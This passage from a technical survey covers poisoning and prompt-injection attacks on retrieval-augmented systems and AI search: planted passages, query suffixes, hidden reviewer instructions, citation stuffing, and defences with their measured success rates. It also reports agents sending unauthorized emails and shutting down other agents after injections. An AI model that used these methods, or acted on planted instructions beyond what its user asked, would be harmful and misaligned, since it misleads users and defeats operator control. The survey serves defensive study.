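| Question and instruction, without hijack text | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Plain injection that mentions the question | 60% | 31% | 61% |
| All three parts, black-box | 91% | 97% | 90% |
| All three parts, white-box | 80% | 81% | 84% |

The attack in the first row failed at retrieval, since no text without the question reached the model. In the second row, the texts filled nearly all five slots, but the model followed the order less than a quarter of the time. The plain injection on HotpotQA also filled the slots and worked for only 31% of questions. This small model usually did not follow the order until the attacker added wording that others had already found effective against language models.

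The white-box version did worse than the black-box version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the swapped words caused this, and PoisonedRAG suggests the same explanation.

As with PoisonedRAG, almost all the retrieved passages were planted texts. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the number of retrieved passages to ten, about half were planted, and the black-box success rate with Llama 3 fell from 91% to 69% on Natural Questions. It fell less on the other two benchmarks, to 87% on HotpotQA and 84% on MS-MARCO. Rewording the user's question before retrieval lowered the rate by only 4 to 11 points on the three benchmarks.

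The test phrase is convenient because no clean run would produce it by chance, but it also makes the attack easier. Printing a meaningless phrase contradicts nothing in the documents, whereas answering "1931" contradicts every genuine page about the bridge. The attack is also not strictly "black-box", because the published procedure chooses among hijack texts by running the retriever's own encoders. An outsider could do this only with a copy of the retriever or a good substitute. Texts chosen for one retriever still worked on others, with success rates between 63% and 94%.

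### PIDP-Attack and the altered question

A HijackRAG attacker must know the question in advance. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by having the attacker both plant a few passages in the corpus and add a suffix to whatever the user types, for example through a compromised browser plug-in or a server that relays requests. The attack is therefore only partly indirect, and someone who can only write to the corpus cannot carry it out.

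The attacker first picks a target question $S$ and a false answer to it. Each planted passage begins with $S$ and continues with about 100 words supporting the false answer. The suffix $\delta(S)$ contains $S$ and an order to answer it, so the system receives

$$q'=q\oplus\delta(S)$$

Suppose a user asks when the last ferry leaves, and the suffix adds a question about when the Ostrel Bridge opened. The addition moves the query's embedding closer to the planted notes about the bridge, so the retriever returns them. The model's prompt then contains an instruction to answer the bridge question and several passages that give the answer as 1931.

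Combining the suffix with planted passages succeeded in 98.1% of cases on average across three benchmarks and eight language models, compared with 45.8% for the suffix alone and 92% for PoisonedRAG. Wang and colleagues attribute the suffix's low rate to the honest passages, which often lead the model to ignore the injected instruction. The planted passages remove that obstacle by providing evidence that agrees with the instruction.

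The 98.1% success rate is less alarming than it looks. An attack counts as successful when the false answer appears anywhere in the response, whatever the user asked. A user who asked for a ferry time and got "1931" would know at once that something had gone wrong. An attacker who can rewrite every request may also be able to rewrite the replies, and would then have little need to plant anything.

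### Results from whole pipelines and live search engines

*Rag 'n Roll* tested attacks in which a planted document had to pass through every stage of an ordinary system. De Stefano and colleagues used 119 questions, one genuine document for each, and 3,000 unrelated documents. The attacker planted one document per question without knowing the system's settings or the user's exact wording. The default system used Llama 3 8B to write the answers. The planted documents contained false answers, not instructions, so the results show more about the obstacles in a pipeline than about how readily a model follows commands.

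| What the attacker planted | False answer only | Both answers | Correct answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| A plain false document | 19.3% | 18.5% | 42.9% | 19.3% |
| The same, with the question copied at the top | 23.5% | 19.3% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| The same, with the question copied just before the false claim | 38.7% | 19.3% | 38.7% | 3.4% |

The last two rows differ only in where the copied question is placed. If it is at the top of a long document, the splitter often puts it in a different passage from the false claim, so the retriever returns a passage that matches the question but doesn't answer it. Placing the question immediately before the claim keeps them together. A splitter can also separate an injected instruction from the text meant to get it retrieved.

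Most of the attacks that worked better than a plain document succeeded about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if answers containing both versions count as successes. De Stefano and colleagues then combined the settings that had looked safest, including GPT-4 and 12 retrieved passages. The plain document still produced a false answer for 21.0% of questions, and a version that a small model had rewritten to rank well did so for 42.9%. Adding genuine documents helped more, lowering the attack success rate from about 60% with one genuine document to about 45% with four in a smaller test with 20 questions and six planted documents per question.

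In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested the attack on products that people were using. Their preference manipulation attacks put text on a web page that pushed a model to recommend the page's product and discredit its competitors. The attacks worked on Bing's and Perplexity's AI search, and similar text in plug-in descriptions influenced which tools GPT-4 and Claude selected. They described the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by injecting text but sellers and users are all worse off when every seller does it. The models have since changed, so the experiments show what was possible in 2024 and do not measure today's risk.

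People have planted such instructions outside experiments too. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* found 17 research preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give positive assessments, some in white text or tiny fonts. The writers presumably expected reviewers to give the papers to a language model, just as an attacker expects a RAG system to retrieve a page. We can't tell from this finding how often the instructions worked.

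An attacker can also change a document after the operator starts relying on it. *Caging the Agents* describes a case where someone persuaded an AI agent to keep its "constitution" in an online file that outsiders could edit. Orders later appeared in the file, disguised as holidays with their own customs, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorized emails. A RAG system runs a similar risk if it checks a page only once but keeps fetching new versions.

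### Defences that mark text or retrain the model

The easiest defence is to mark retrieved text as untrusted. The operator puts each passage between delimiters and tells the model to use the text inside them only as source material and not to follow any instructions in it. But an attacker who knows the delimiters can write the closing one inside a planted passage, so that the next sentence seems to come from the operator.

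Hines and colleagues (2024) proposed a stronger way to mark retrieved text, called spotlighting. One version replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole passage and an attacker cannot close it early. Any order in the bridge note is then marked too. In their experiments with GPT models, spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. It still fails if the model follows an order in marked text.

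StruQ (short for "structured queries"), by Chen, Piet, Sitawarin and Wagner (2024), separates instructions from data in both the formatting and the training. As in a database command with slots, a program in front of the model puts the operator's instruction and the retrieved data into separate fields marked with reserved tokens, and strips any imitation of those tokens from the data. The developers then train the model on examples where the data field contains orders and the correct response ignores them. An outsider can no longer forge the boundary between the fields, but the model still reads them as one sequence and relies on its training to ignore orders in the data.

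SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, also shows the model what it should avoid. Each training example has a prompt $x$ containing an injected order, a preferred response $y_w$ that does the user's task and a rejected response $y_l$ that follows the order. For the bridge, $y_w$ would answer from the genuine evidence and $y_l$ would obey the planted note. Training with direct preference optimization, or DPO, minimizes

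$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. StruQ's training only raises the probability of the preferred response, so SecAlign also trains the model directly against obeying the injected instruction.

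Such training can make a model more likely to go beyond what the user asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compared SecAlign-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it came from, as an email assistant. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have replied to anyone. When emails falsely claimed that a reply had already been approved, SecAlign sent one in 88.2% of cases and the original model in 54.0%. With neutral emails, the rates were 85.1% and 49.8%. The false claim added only three or four percentage points, and both models often sent replies without it.

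Another test used 4,300 injections that people had written for a public challenge. Neither model obeyed any of them. But when asked to summarize each email and flag suspicious content, the original model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. An operator who wants to find and remove planted pages would therefore lose useful warnings by choosing SecAlign, which is trained to disregard injections.

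### Defences that detect or cut out the injected text

DataSentinel, by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), is a detector that checks each document before the generator reads it. It tells a second language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then appends the document. The detector accepts the document only if the reply contains the key, because a missing key probably means that the model followed an instruction in the document instead.

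An attacker might write an instruction that controls the generator but lets the bait model repeat the key. To counter this, DataSentinel trains the bait model as a game with alternating steps. One step searches for injections that evade the detector, and the next adjusts the detector to catch them. DataSentinel deliberately makes the bait model easy to hijack, because a model that resisted the instruction would repeat the key and let the document through.

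If someone adds an instruction to a long encyclopedia article on the Ostrel Bridge, rejecting the whole document also removes the correct date. PromptLocate (2025), from an overlapping group of researchers, tries to find the injected text within a document. It divides the document into segments that are each coherent in meaning, identifies the ones that contain injected instructions, and then looks for any data the attacker supplied with them. The operator can delete the injected text and keep the rest. The injected text is also evidence of what the attacker wanted.

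None of these methods is designed to catch a page that just states that the bridge opened in 1931. The bait model would repeat its key, and PromptLocate would find no instruction to cut. An attacker can also phrase an order as ordinary information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of professional emails, with only one email in each pair claiming that the assistant already had authority to act. They tested whether two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, could tell the two emails apart.

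AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen suspicious email higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing yields 0.5. The two versions had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. The test was hard for any detector that reads only the email, because nothing in the email shows whether the claimed authority is real.

### How well current models resist

The newest models follow injected instructions far less often than the small models that HijackRAG targeted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded against the model in the company's internal tests, compared with 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that such figures measure how often attacks succeed in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

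The internal tests use attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. A model should do well against an attacker it was trained against, so results from outside the company are more informative. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI security, tried 1,810 selected attacks from its public competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, these rates would mean about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. Even a low success rate per attempt can therefore add up to a substantial risk when an attacker can plant text on many pages.

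In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on Gray Swan's benchmark. A review of the system card for the next version, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes a further improvement against indirect injection.

These tests concern agents that take actions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios. The organizers designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Eighteen involved agents with tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare, 15 involved coding agents, and the other eight involved agents operating a computer. In one example, planted text makes an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. The organizers chose actions that are always clearly against the user's interests.

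A model may refuse to leak a password because the act is plainly harmful, but a wrong opening date such as "1931" looks like any other answer. The low rates in the system cards therefore give good reason to expect that current models will resist a crude order in the bridge note, but they provide much less evidence about a subtle request to prefer one source.

### Whether anyone can solve it

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no defence can stop every injection without also blocking legitimate requests. They begin by observing that the distinction between data and instructions is often the wrong one to make. For example, an email might ask an assistant to process a travel refund and add that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should act on a real approval, but acting on a false one would be a security failure, and the email's wording is the same in both cases.

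They analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions the sender may pass it on. An injection usually misrepresents one of these. For example, a planted bridge note may be written as a message from the system's operator, which falsifies the sender, or include a false statement that the operator has approved a correction, which falsifies the conditions.

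The formal argument imagines two situations that look identical to the system after it has checked everything it can. In one, a request is honest. In the other, an attacker has produced the same text. Since the system sees no difference, it must act with the same probability $p$ in both:

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds})+\Pr(\text{honest request blocked})=p+(1-p)=1$$

A system that acts on such requests 10% of the time blocks 90% of attacks but also 90% of honest requests. In the bridge case, a page might contain a notice that the city archive has corrected the opening date to 1931. Archives do correct dates, and a system that ignored every correction would eventually give outdated answers.

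The proof is sound, but it does not show how often such indistinguishable pairs occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the frequency depends on what the system can verify. A digital signature from the archive, or a check of its own catalogue, would distinguish a real correction from a forged one. They also claim, more broadly, that attackers can invent new contexts without limit, while each check covers only some of them.

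Their experiments show that the problem is practical as well as theoretical. An attacking model rewrote emails until an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply that its user had not authorized. The attacker could read the assistant's instructions and had three independent attempts of up to 15 rounds each. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted email thread. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, at rates from 63.3% for GPT-5.4 to 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. All of these models predate GPT-6 Astra. The operator's instructions allowed the assistant to act when it judged that appropriate, which made the test harder for the assistant than a flat prohibition would have.

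The opposing view is that designers should stop relying on the model's judgement. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al.) describes a system called CaMeL that uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break the operator's rules. An instruction in a document cannot change the program, because the model that writes the program never sees the document. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for a system with no defence.

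Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that complete isolation also makes an agent ignore real approvals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes isolation as effective but notes that it limits an agent's ability to combine information from different sources. The first objection matters less for question answering. A retrieved page about a bridge almost never contains a legitimate instruction to the system, and ignoring the occasional request to cite a newer edition does little harm. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that separating data from instructions is justified in simple uses.

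Isolation has a different weakness here, because a question-answering system produces only text, and CaMeL protects actions and excludes attacks that only change the text a user reads. A designer could go further by giving each of the five passages about the Ostrel Bridge to a separate model call that returns only a year. Ordinary code would then choose the most common year and attach the citations. An instruction to drop the city archive from the citation list would have no effect, because no model writes that list. An instruction to refuse would remove only one passage from the count.

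An instruction to answer "1931" would still make the model answer 1931 from the passage containing it, just as a false statement would. If the attacker's three notes filled three of the five slots, 1931 would win the vote three to two. The design can turn prompt injection into knowledge poisoning, but it can't identify which passages are true. It may also reduce accuracy. When De Stefano and colleagues tried a related design, in which the model answered from each passage separately and then merged the results, the share of correct answers with nothing planted fell to about 20%.

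## Padding a source with citations to win the model's trust

When retrieved passages disagree and none contains an instruction, the model has to choose between them based on their text. An attacker can try to influence that choice by citation stuffing, which means adding citations to a planted passage to make it look better researched than the genuine ones. Attackers often add statistics and use a confident tone as well.

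A plain planted note about the Ostrel Bridge might say only that it opened in 1931. A padded note cites an engineering yearbook and the proceedings of a learned society for the date, with volume and page numbers, and adds that construction took 26 months. Neither volume mentions the bridge. One of the genuine pages, on the city's website, gives 1927 without a reference. Someone who judged the padded note and the city's page by appearance might well prefer the padded note.

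The generator in an ordinary RAG system cannot look up the works a source cites. It reads only the text of each reference, so a real reference and an invented one look alike unless the model recognizes the cited work from training. Khurana and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up from their training text the human habit of treating a citation as a quick sign that a source can be trusted.

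Padding can also make a note harder to retrieve. Under the BM25 settings described earlier, references that double the length of a short note without repeating "Ostrel" would lower the word's multiplier from 1.26 to 1.00. The splitter may also separate the claim from a reference list at the end of the note, so an attacker would do better to put the references in the same sentence as the date.

ToxicRAG's planted texts combine the names of institutions with a story, and the story may account for most of the attack's success, so the result does not show whether references help. To measure the effect of references, an experiment has to add them to a text without changing anything else.

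### Experiments in which padding made a page more prominent

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" and tested nine ways of rewriting a web page so that an AI search engine would use more of it. One was to add citations from credible sources. The researchers meant to help honest site owners. For each of 1,000 test questions, they took the top five Google results, picked one page at random and had a language model rewrite it. GPT-3.5 then answered the question from all five pages, with citations.

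They measured how much of the answer came from the rewritten page. If $S$ is the set of sentences in the answer, $S_c$ the sentences that cite page $c$, and $|s|$ the number of words in sentence $s$, the page's share is

$$\text{share}(c)=\frac{\sum_{s\in S_c}|s|}{\sum_{s\in S}|s|}$$

When several pages support the same sentence, the score divides its words equally among them. A second version of the score gives less weight to sentences later in the answer. Adding citations raised this second score from 19.3% to 24.6%, a relative gain of 27%. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that optimization can increase visibility by 40%.

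In one example, a page already said that the Swiss eat 11 to 12 kilos of chocolate per person each year. The rewrite attributed the figure to a survey by an "International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility more than doubled. Martinez (2026) notes in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, that the experiment did little to ensure that added references and statistics were true. That makes the result more relevant to citation stuffing, because an attacker's references would also be untrue.

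When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the top page lost 30.3%. The pages' shares of visibility add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose. An attacker's page may well rank low, but the experiment differs from an attack because the attacker could not add citations to the four pages above it.

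The score does not show whether the model treated the page's claim as true. Suppose a planted page gives 1931 as the date for the bridge, and the answer says that one page gives 1931 but the city archive records 1927. That sentence cites the planted page, so it counts toward the page's score, even though the reader learns the correct date.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, tested such rewrites as attacks on newer models. They define the attack as a malicious use of generative engine optimization in which the rewritten page stays faithful to the facts in the original. The rewrite therefore gives fact-checkers and injection detectors no false statement or injected instruction to find. For each question, they collected ten web pages and rewrote one of them with each of seven methods. These included Aggarwal and colleagues' approach and AutoGEO, which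 learns its rewriting rules instead of using a fixed recipe (*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, 2025). A reranker then chose five of the ten pages for the model.

An attack counted as successful if the answer cited the rewritten page. Over 616 test cases, the success rate averaged 50.32% across five models, ranging from 45.45% for GPT-5.5 to 52.92% for Claude Opus 4.8. These rates do not show how much the rewriting helped, because the main results do not include a rate for the same pages before rewriting. The reranker put the rewritten page in the top five in 345 of the 616 cases (56%), compared with the 50% expected for a page chosen at random from ten. When the rewritten page reached the top five, the models cited it about 90% of the time, but the prompt required a citation after every sentence, so they may have cited most of what they received.

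Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate the page's influence on each answer from 0 to 4. The average was about 1.4, between 1 ("minor or generic overlap") and 2 (the page supports some of the content but isn't its main basis). These experiments show that models often use a rewritten page, but they don't test whether a model would accept 1931 over 1927 because of a reference.

### Experiments in which references did little

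Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, came closer to the bridge problem by making models choose between two contradictory passages. They collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. The model read one passage arguing for yes and one arguing for no, and had to answer using only those texts. A passage's win rate is the share of contests in which the model gives that passage's answer:

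$$\text{WR}(p_{\text{yes}},q)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_{\text{no}}}\big[\mathbb{I}\big(f(p_{\text{yes}},p,q)=\text{yes}\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's answer to question $q$, and $P_{\text{no}}$ is the set of opposing passages. Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, because models can favour whichever text comes first or last.

Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the passages that argued for yes, and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references had a neutral to negative effect on the win rate, as did making the style more confident, technical or objective. Edits that tied the passage more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially. One of the simplest added an opening line introducing the text as being about the question, followed by the question.

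This fits the suspicion that the question copied into a PoisonedRAG note influences the model as well as the retriever. An attacker who can add one more sentence about the Ostrel Bridge would therefore do better to restate the question than to cite a yearbook. However, the models date from 2023, and the editing prompt asked for references without any change to the content. A reference that seemed to supply new evidence might have influenced the models more.

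The researchers also asked models to rate the credibility of single passages from one to five. These ratings had little correlation with the win rates, so a tester cannot tell whether padding works by asking the model how credible a page looks.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, repeated most of Aggarwal and colleagues' rewrites on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. They covered three kinds of question answering (web questions, news and debates) and three kinds of product recommendation. Their measure was how many places a page moved up in the order in which the answer cited its sources. The table sets their results for web questions beside the original ones:

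| Change to the page | Position-adjusted share of the answer (19.3% if unedited) | Places gained in the citation order |
|---|---|---|
| Add references | 24.6% | 0.03 |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | −0.53 |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | 0.00 |
| Use an authoritative tone | 21.3% | −0.04 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | 0.03 |
| Put the page first in the model's input | not tested | 0.87 |

Adding references also moved pages down by 0.10 places for news questions and 0.15 for debates. No rewrite produced a statistically significant gain on any of the three question-answering tasks with GPT-4o mini, or on any task with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Putting the page first in the model's input had a much larger effect than any change to its text. An attacker controls that position only indirectly, by getting the page to rank well.

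Neither experiment gives good evidence that an authoritative tone helps a source. The tone raised the source's share of the answer by only two percentage points, which Aggarwal and colleagues did not count as a significant improvement.

### Why the same edit gives different results

Part of the difference comes from the measures. If an answer still cites the planted page third but gives it 25 words instead of 20, the page's share grows while its position stays the same. Puerto and colleagues attribute the whole disagreement to this, and argue that the original position-adjusted scores also show a general decrease. The published scores do not support that. Adding references raised the position-adjusted share from 19.3% to 24.6%, almost the same gain as without the adjustment. The two experiments also used different models and pages, so the measures may not be the only cause.

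Wan and colleagues measured a third outcome, which side of a dispute the model takes. This is the most relevant of the three for someone trying to get the answer "1931", because a page can take up more of an answer without changing its conclusion.

All these experiments give the model a set of pages, so they leave out most of the search. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes using a fixed pool of documents as the field's standard protocol. Martinez reports one exception, SAGEO Arena, which runs 2,700 queries through a full search of 171,003 documents. There, rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to be among the top 20 results, 16% less likely to be in the top ten after reranking, and 6% less likely to be cited.

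If these are relative changes, the pages that reached the top ten became more likely to be cited, by a factor of $0.94/0.84\approx1.12$. The rewriting helped pages the model read, but it kept enough pages from being read to cause a net loss. These averages cover several kinds of rewriting, so they do not show the effect of references alone. But they mean that a tester who inserts a padded note straight into the model's input could report success for a change that would hurt the attacker in the full system.

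The studies of rewriting also did not test a determined attacker. Puerto and colleagues tested only honest edits, and say that malicious ones need to be evaluated separately, with an attacker who adapts to the system. Such an attacker could invent a reference tailored to the exact claim, try several versions on a substitute model and keep the most effective one. The null results therefore show that adding references does not work reliably in general, but a particular reference might still work.

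### AuthorityBench and the split over false claims

Khurana and colleagues built AuthorityBench to separate the effect of a citation from the truth of the claim beside it. Its two-by-two design crosses true and false claims with real and invented citations. The same claims also appear with no citation, which provides the baseline. In terms of the bridge, the four combinations are:

- 1927 with a real citation
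- 1927 with an invented citation
- 1931 with a real citation
- 1931 with an invented citation

The benchmark has 220,564 prompts based on 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each citation gives an author, a venue and a year, in one of 40 wordings. Three small models answered the full set, and four others answered a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. Another language model judged whether each answer contained a false statement, and two researchers checked 1,500 of the answers.

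| Model | Errors on true claims with an invented citation | Rise over no citation, in points | Effect of an invented citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | more errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | more errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | more errors |
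| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | no clear change |

Invented citations made every model 3 to 22 points worse on true claims. On false claims, they lowered the error rate by 6.5 to 13.9 points for Llama, GPT and Claude, and raised it by up to 4.6 points for the two Gemma models and Phi-4.

The three models that improved on false claims also worsened the most on true ones. Both results would follow if the models became more inclined to reject any claim with a citation. For these models, an invented yearbook reference beside "1931" might make them less likely to accept the false date. The attacker could expect a small gain with the Gemma models and Phi-4.

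Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini, so the suspicion does not depend on spotting a fake. An invented paper in a leading journal had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal, so an attacker would gain nothing by naming a famous journal.

The wording of the citation mattered more. Citations that began with "According to" and the source were among the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models. Giving only an author's name and a year was the least harmful format for six.

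The effect also varied by subject. With an invented citation, error rates on true claims of general knowledge, which would include a bridge's opening date, ranged from 35% to 77%. Invented citations had the least effect on legal claims, perhaps because legal citations have a distinctive form. DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims was 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from other fields.

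Khurana and colleagues describe a true claim with an invented citation as the worst condition for every model, but in their own baselines two models did worse on false claims with no citation. Gemma 3 4B erred on 42.2% of these claims and DeepSeek on 19.4%, both higher than their rates in the table. The judge also gave each answer a single yes-or-no label, so an error on a true claim might be a denial of the claim or a false statement about the source in an answer that accepts the claim.

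AuthorityBench puts one claim with one citation in the prompt, with no retrieved passages to compare it against. The model can often check the claim against what it learned in training. It couldn't do that for the fictional Ostrel Bridge, and would instead have several passages giving 1927. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that citations affect models in different directions, but it cannot predict how often a model would give a padded note's answer when the note is one of five passages.

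### When the label comes from the system

The markers in a chat model's input also label the source of each text, and many RAG systems deliver retrieved passages as tool results. If models trusted tool results more than other text, they would extend that trust to any passage delivered this way, including a planted note with no references.

In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 an artificial task in which it had to report the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it lacked a sufficient basis for choosing. Bronder planted a wrong code in different kinds of message. The model adopted the code in none of 22 valid trials when it came from one of the model's own earlier replies, and in 14 of 24 when it came from a tool result. In a repeat four days later, it adopted the code from its own replies in none of 24 trials and from tool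 results in seven of 24.

A third experiment undercut the apparent explanation for this result, that models trust tool results more. Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text in the same message. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it, and in 60 of 60 when the ordinary text did. Presenting text as material to use in the task was enough to make the model adopt the code, whether or not the text was labeled as a tool result.

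Labelling the record as unchecked did not help either. In the first experiment, one version of the tool result had ten extra fields, including a status of "unchecked" and two warnings. The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. The extra fields also reduced its use of correct records, from 11 of 12 trials to three of 12. However, the sample was small, and the experiment did not test the label separately from the other fields.

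The model had no evidence that the planted code was wrong, so it was reasonable to follow the record. In the bridge system, all five passages have the same label, so the label gives the model no reason to prefer 1931 over 1927. The label might matter more if the only alternative to a planted note were the model's own memory. The section on several apparent sources covers how models weigh different kinds of publisher and how repetition changes that.

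### A defence that reranks pages and guides their use

Li and colleagues' defence, GEO Defender, is meant to keep rewritten pages out of the top five, and it gives the generator instructions for handling any that get through.

The first part retrains a small reranker. Each training example contains an original page, its rewritten version and another honest page on the same question. The reranker learns to place both honest pages above the rewritten one. Training uses the same loss as SecAlign, applied to pages instead of responses. It depends on how much training changes the probability that the reranker gives page $d$ for question $q$, from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_\theta$:

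$$r(q,d)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(d\mid q)}{\pi_0(d\mid q)}$$

The loss falls as an honest page's $r$ rises relative to that of the rewritten page. If training lowers a padded bridge page from 0.30 to 0.15 and raises the original from 0.20 to 0.22, their $r$ values are about −0.69 and 0.10, so the loss falls. A further term penalizes any difference in $r$ between the two honest pages, so that the reranker does not promote one over the other.

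The second part adds a list of written rules to the generator's prompt. Each rule describes warning signs and signs that a page is sound despite them, and specifies whether to use the page normally, keep it as a fallback or leave it out. A language model drafts and revises the rules by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that cited it or dropped good evidence. The generator needs no retraining, so the method also works with models available only as a service. Li and colleagues built the defence from just 36 examples, which came from 12 questions and three of the seven rewriting methods.

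GEO Defender cut the average attack success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%. It also worked on the four rewriting methods that it had not seen in training. With GPT-5.5, the two parts contributed differently:

| Defence, with GPT-5.5 | Attack success rate | Use of honest pages, relative to a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36.36% | 71.67% |
| Reranker only | 10.06% | 98.79% |
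| Written rules only | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| Both parts | 5.03% | 86.68% |

The reranker alone removed most of the risk, and the model still used honest pages almost as often as before. Adding the rules halved the number of attacks that still worked but made the model less likely to cite any source. The fixed warning was worse on both counts, leaving most attacks working and making the model less likely to use good evidence.

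The full defence kept 94.12% of benign evidence use on average across the five models. That figure is the total number of citations to honest pages as a percentage of the number in a clean run, so it can exceed 100%, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. The other three models kept 87% to 88%. A judge model found almost no average change in answer quality.

None of the seven rewriting methods was designed to beat GEO Defender, so the results do not cover adaptive attacks. The benchmark also counts every rewritten page as an attack and every other page as benign. If an honest museum used the same software to improve its page about the bridge, the page would resemble an attack, and the benchmark cannot measure how often the reranker would demote such pages. Martinez warns that strict filters against promotion may hurt small publishers that describe their own products accurately.

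### Why the number of references is a poor filter

A much simpler defence would reject pages with many references, or with many references and statistics, but it would also reject good pages. The city archive's history of the Ostrel Bridge might cite council minutes, contracts and newspaper reports to support the date 1927, and the filter would remove it before it removed an unsourced forum comment that gave 1931. An attacker who learned of the filter could delete the references and go back to a plain false statement.

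A filter on references can remove more honest pages than attacks because honest pages are far more common. Li and colleagues' test set contains 616 rewritten pages and 5,544 honest ones. A filter that caught every rewritten page but wrongly rejected 30% of the honest ones would remove 616 attacks and about 1,663 honest pages. In an ordinary corpus, where planted pages are much rarer, nearly every page it removed would be honest.

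Filtering on odd language does no better. Li and colleagues tried a filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. They set the threshold so that about 1% of benign pages in the training set would exceed it. On the test set, the filter flagged 252 of the benign pages (4.5%) but only 15 of the 616 rewritten ones (2.4%), because the rewritten pages were fluent.

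A more selective check would look up the references. Martinez proposes verifiable evidence as one of four tests that separate honest optimization from manipulation. If a system can search the yearbook and finds no mention of the Ostrel Bridge, it can ignore that reference without penalizing pages whose references pass the check. But many genuine references are to printed books or paywalled articles that the system cannot open. If it treated every reference it could not confirm as fake, it would again reject the archive's page.

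## Padding an answer with citations to win the reader's trust

Citation stuffing can also target whoever judges the finished answer. Suppose the system writes that the Ostrel Bridge opened in 1931 and puts three links after the date. A reader may take the three links as a sign that the date is well established and open none of them. An automatic grader that only counts citations also credits the answer without checking whether the links support the date.

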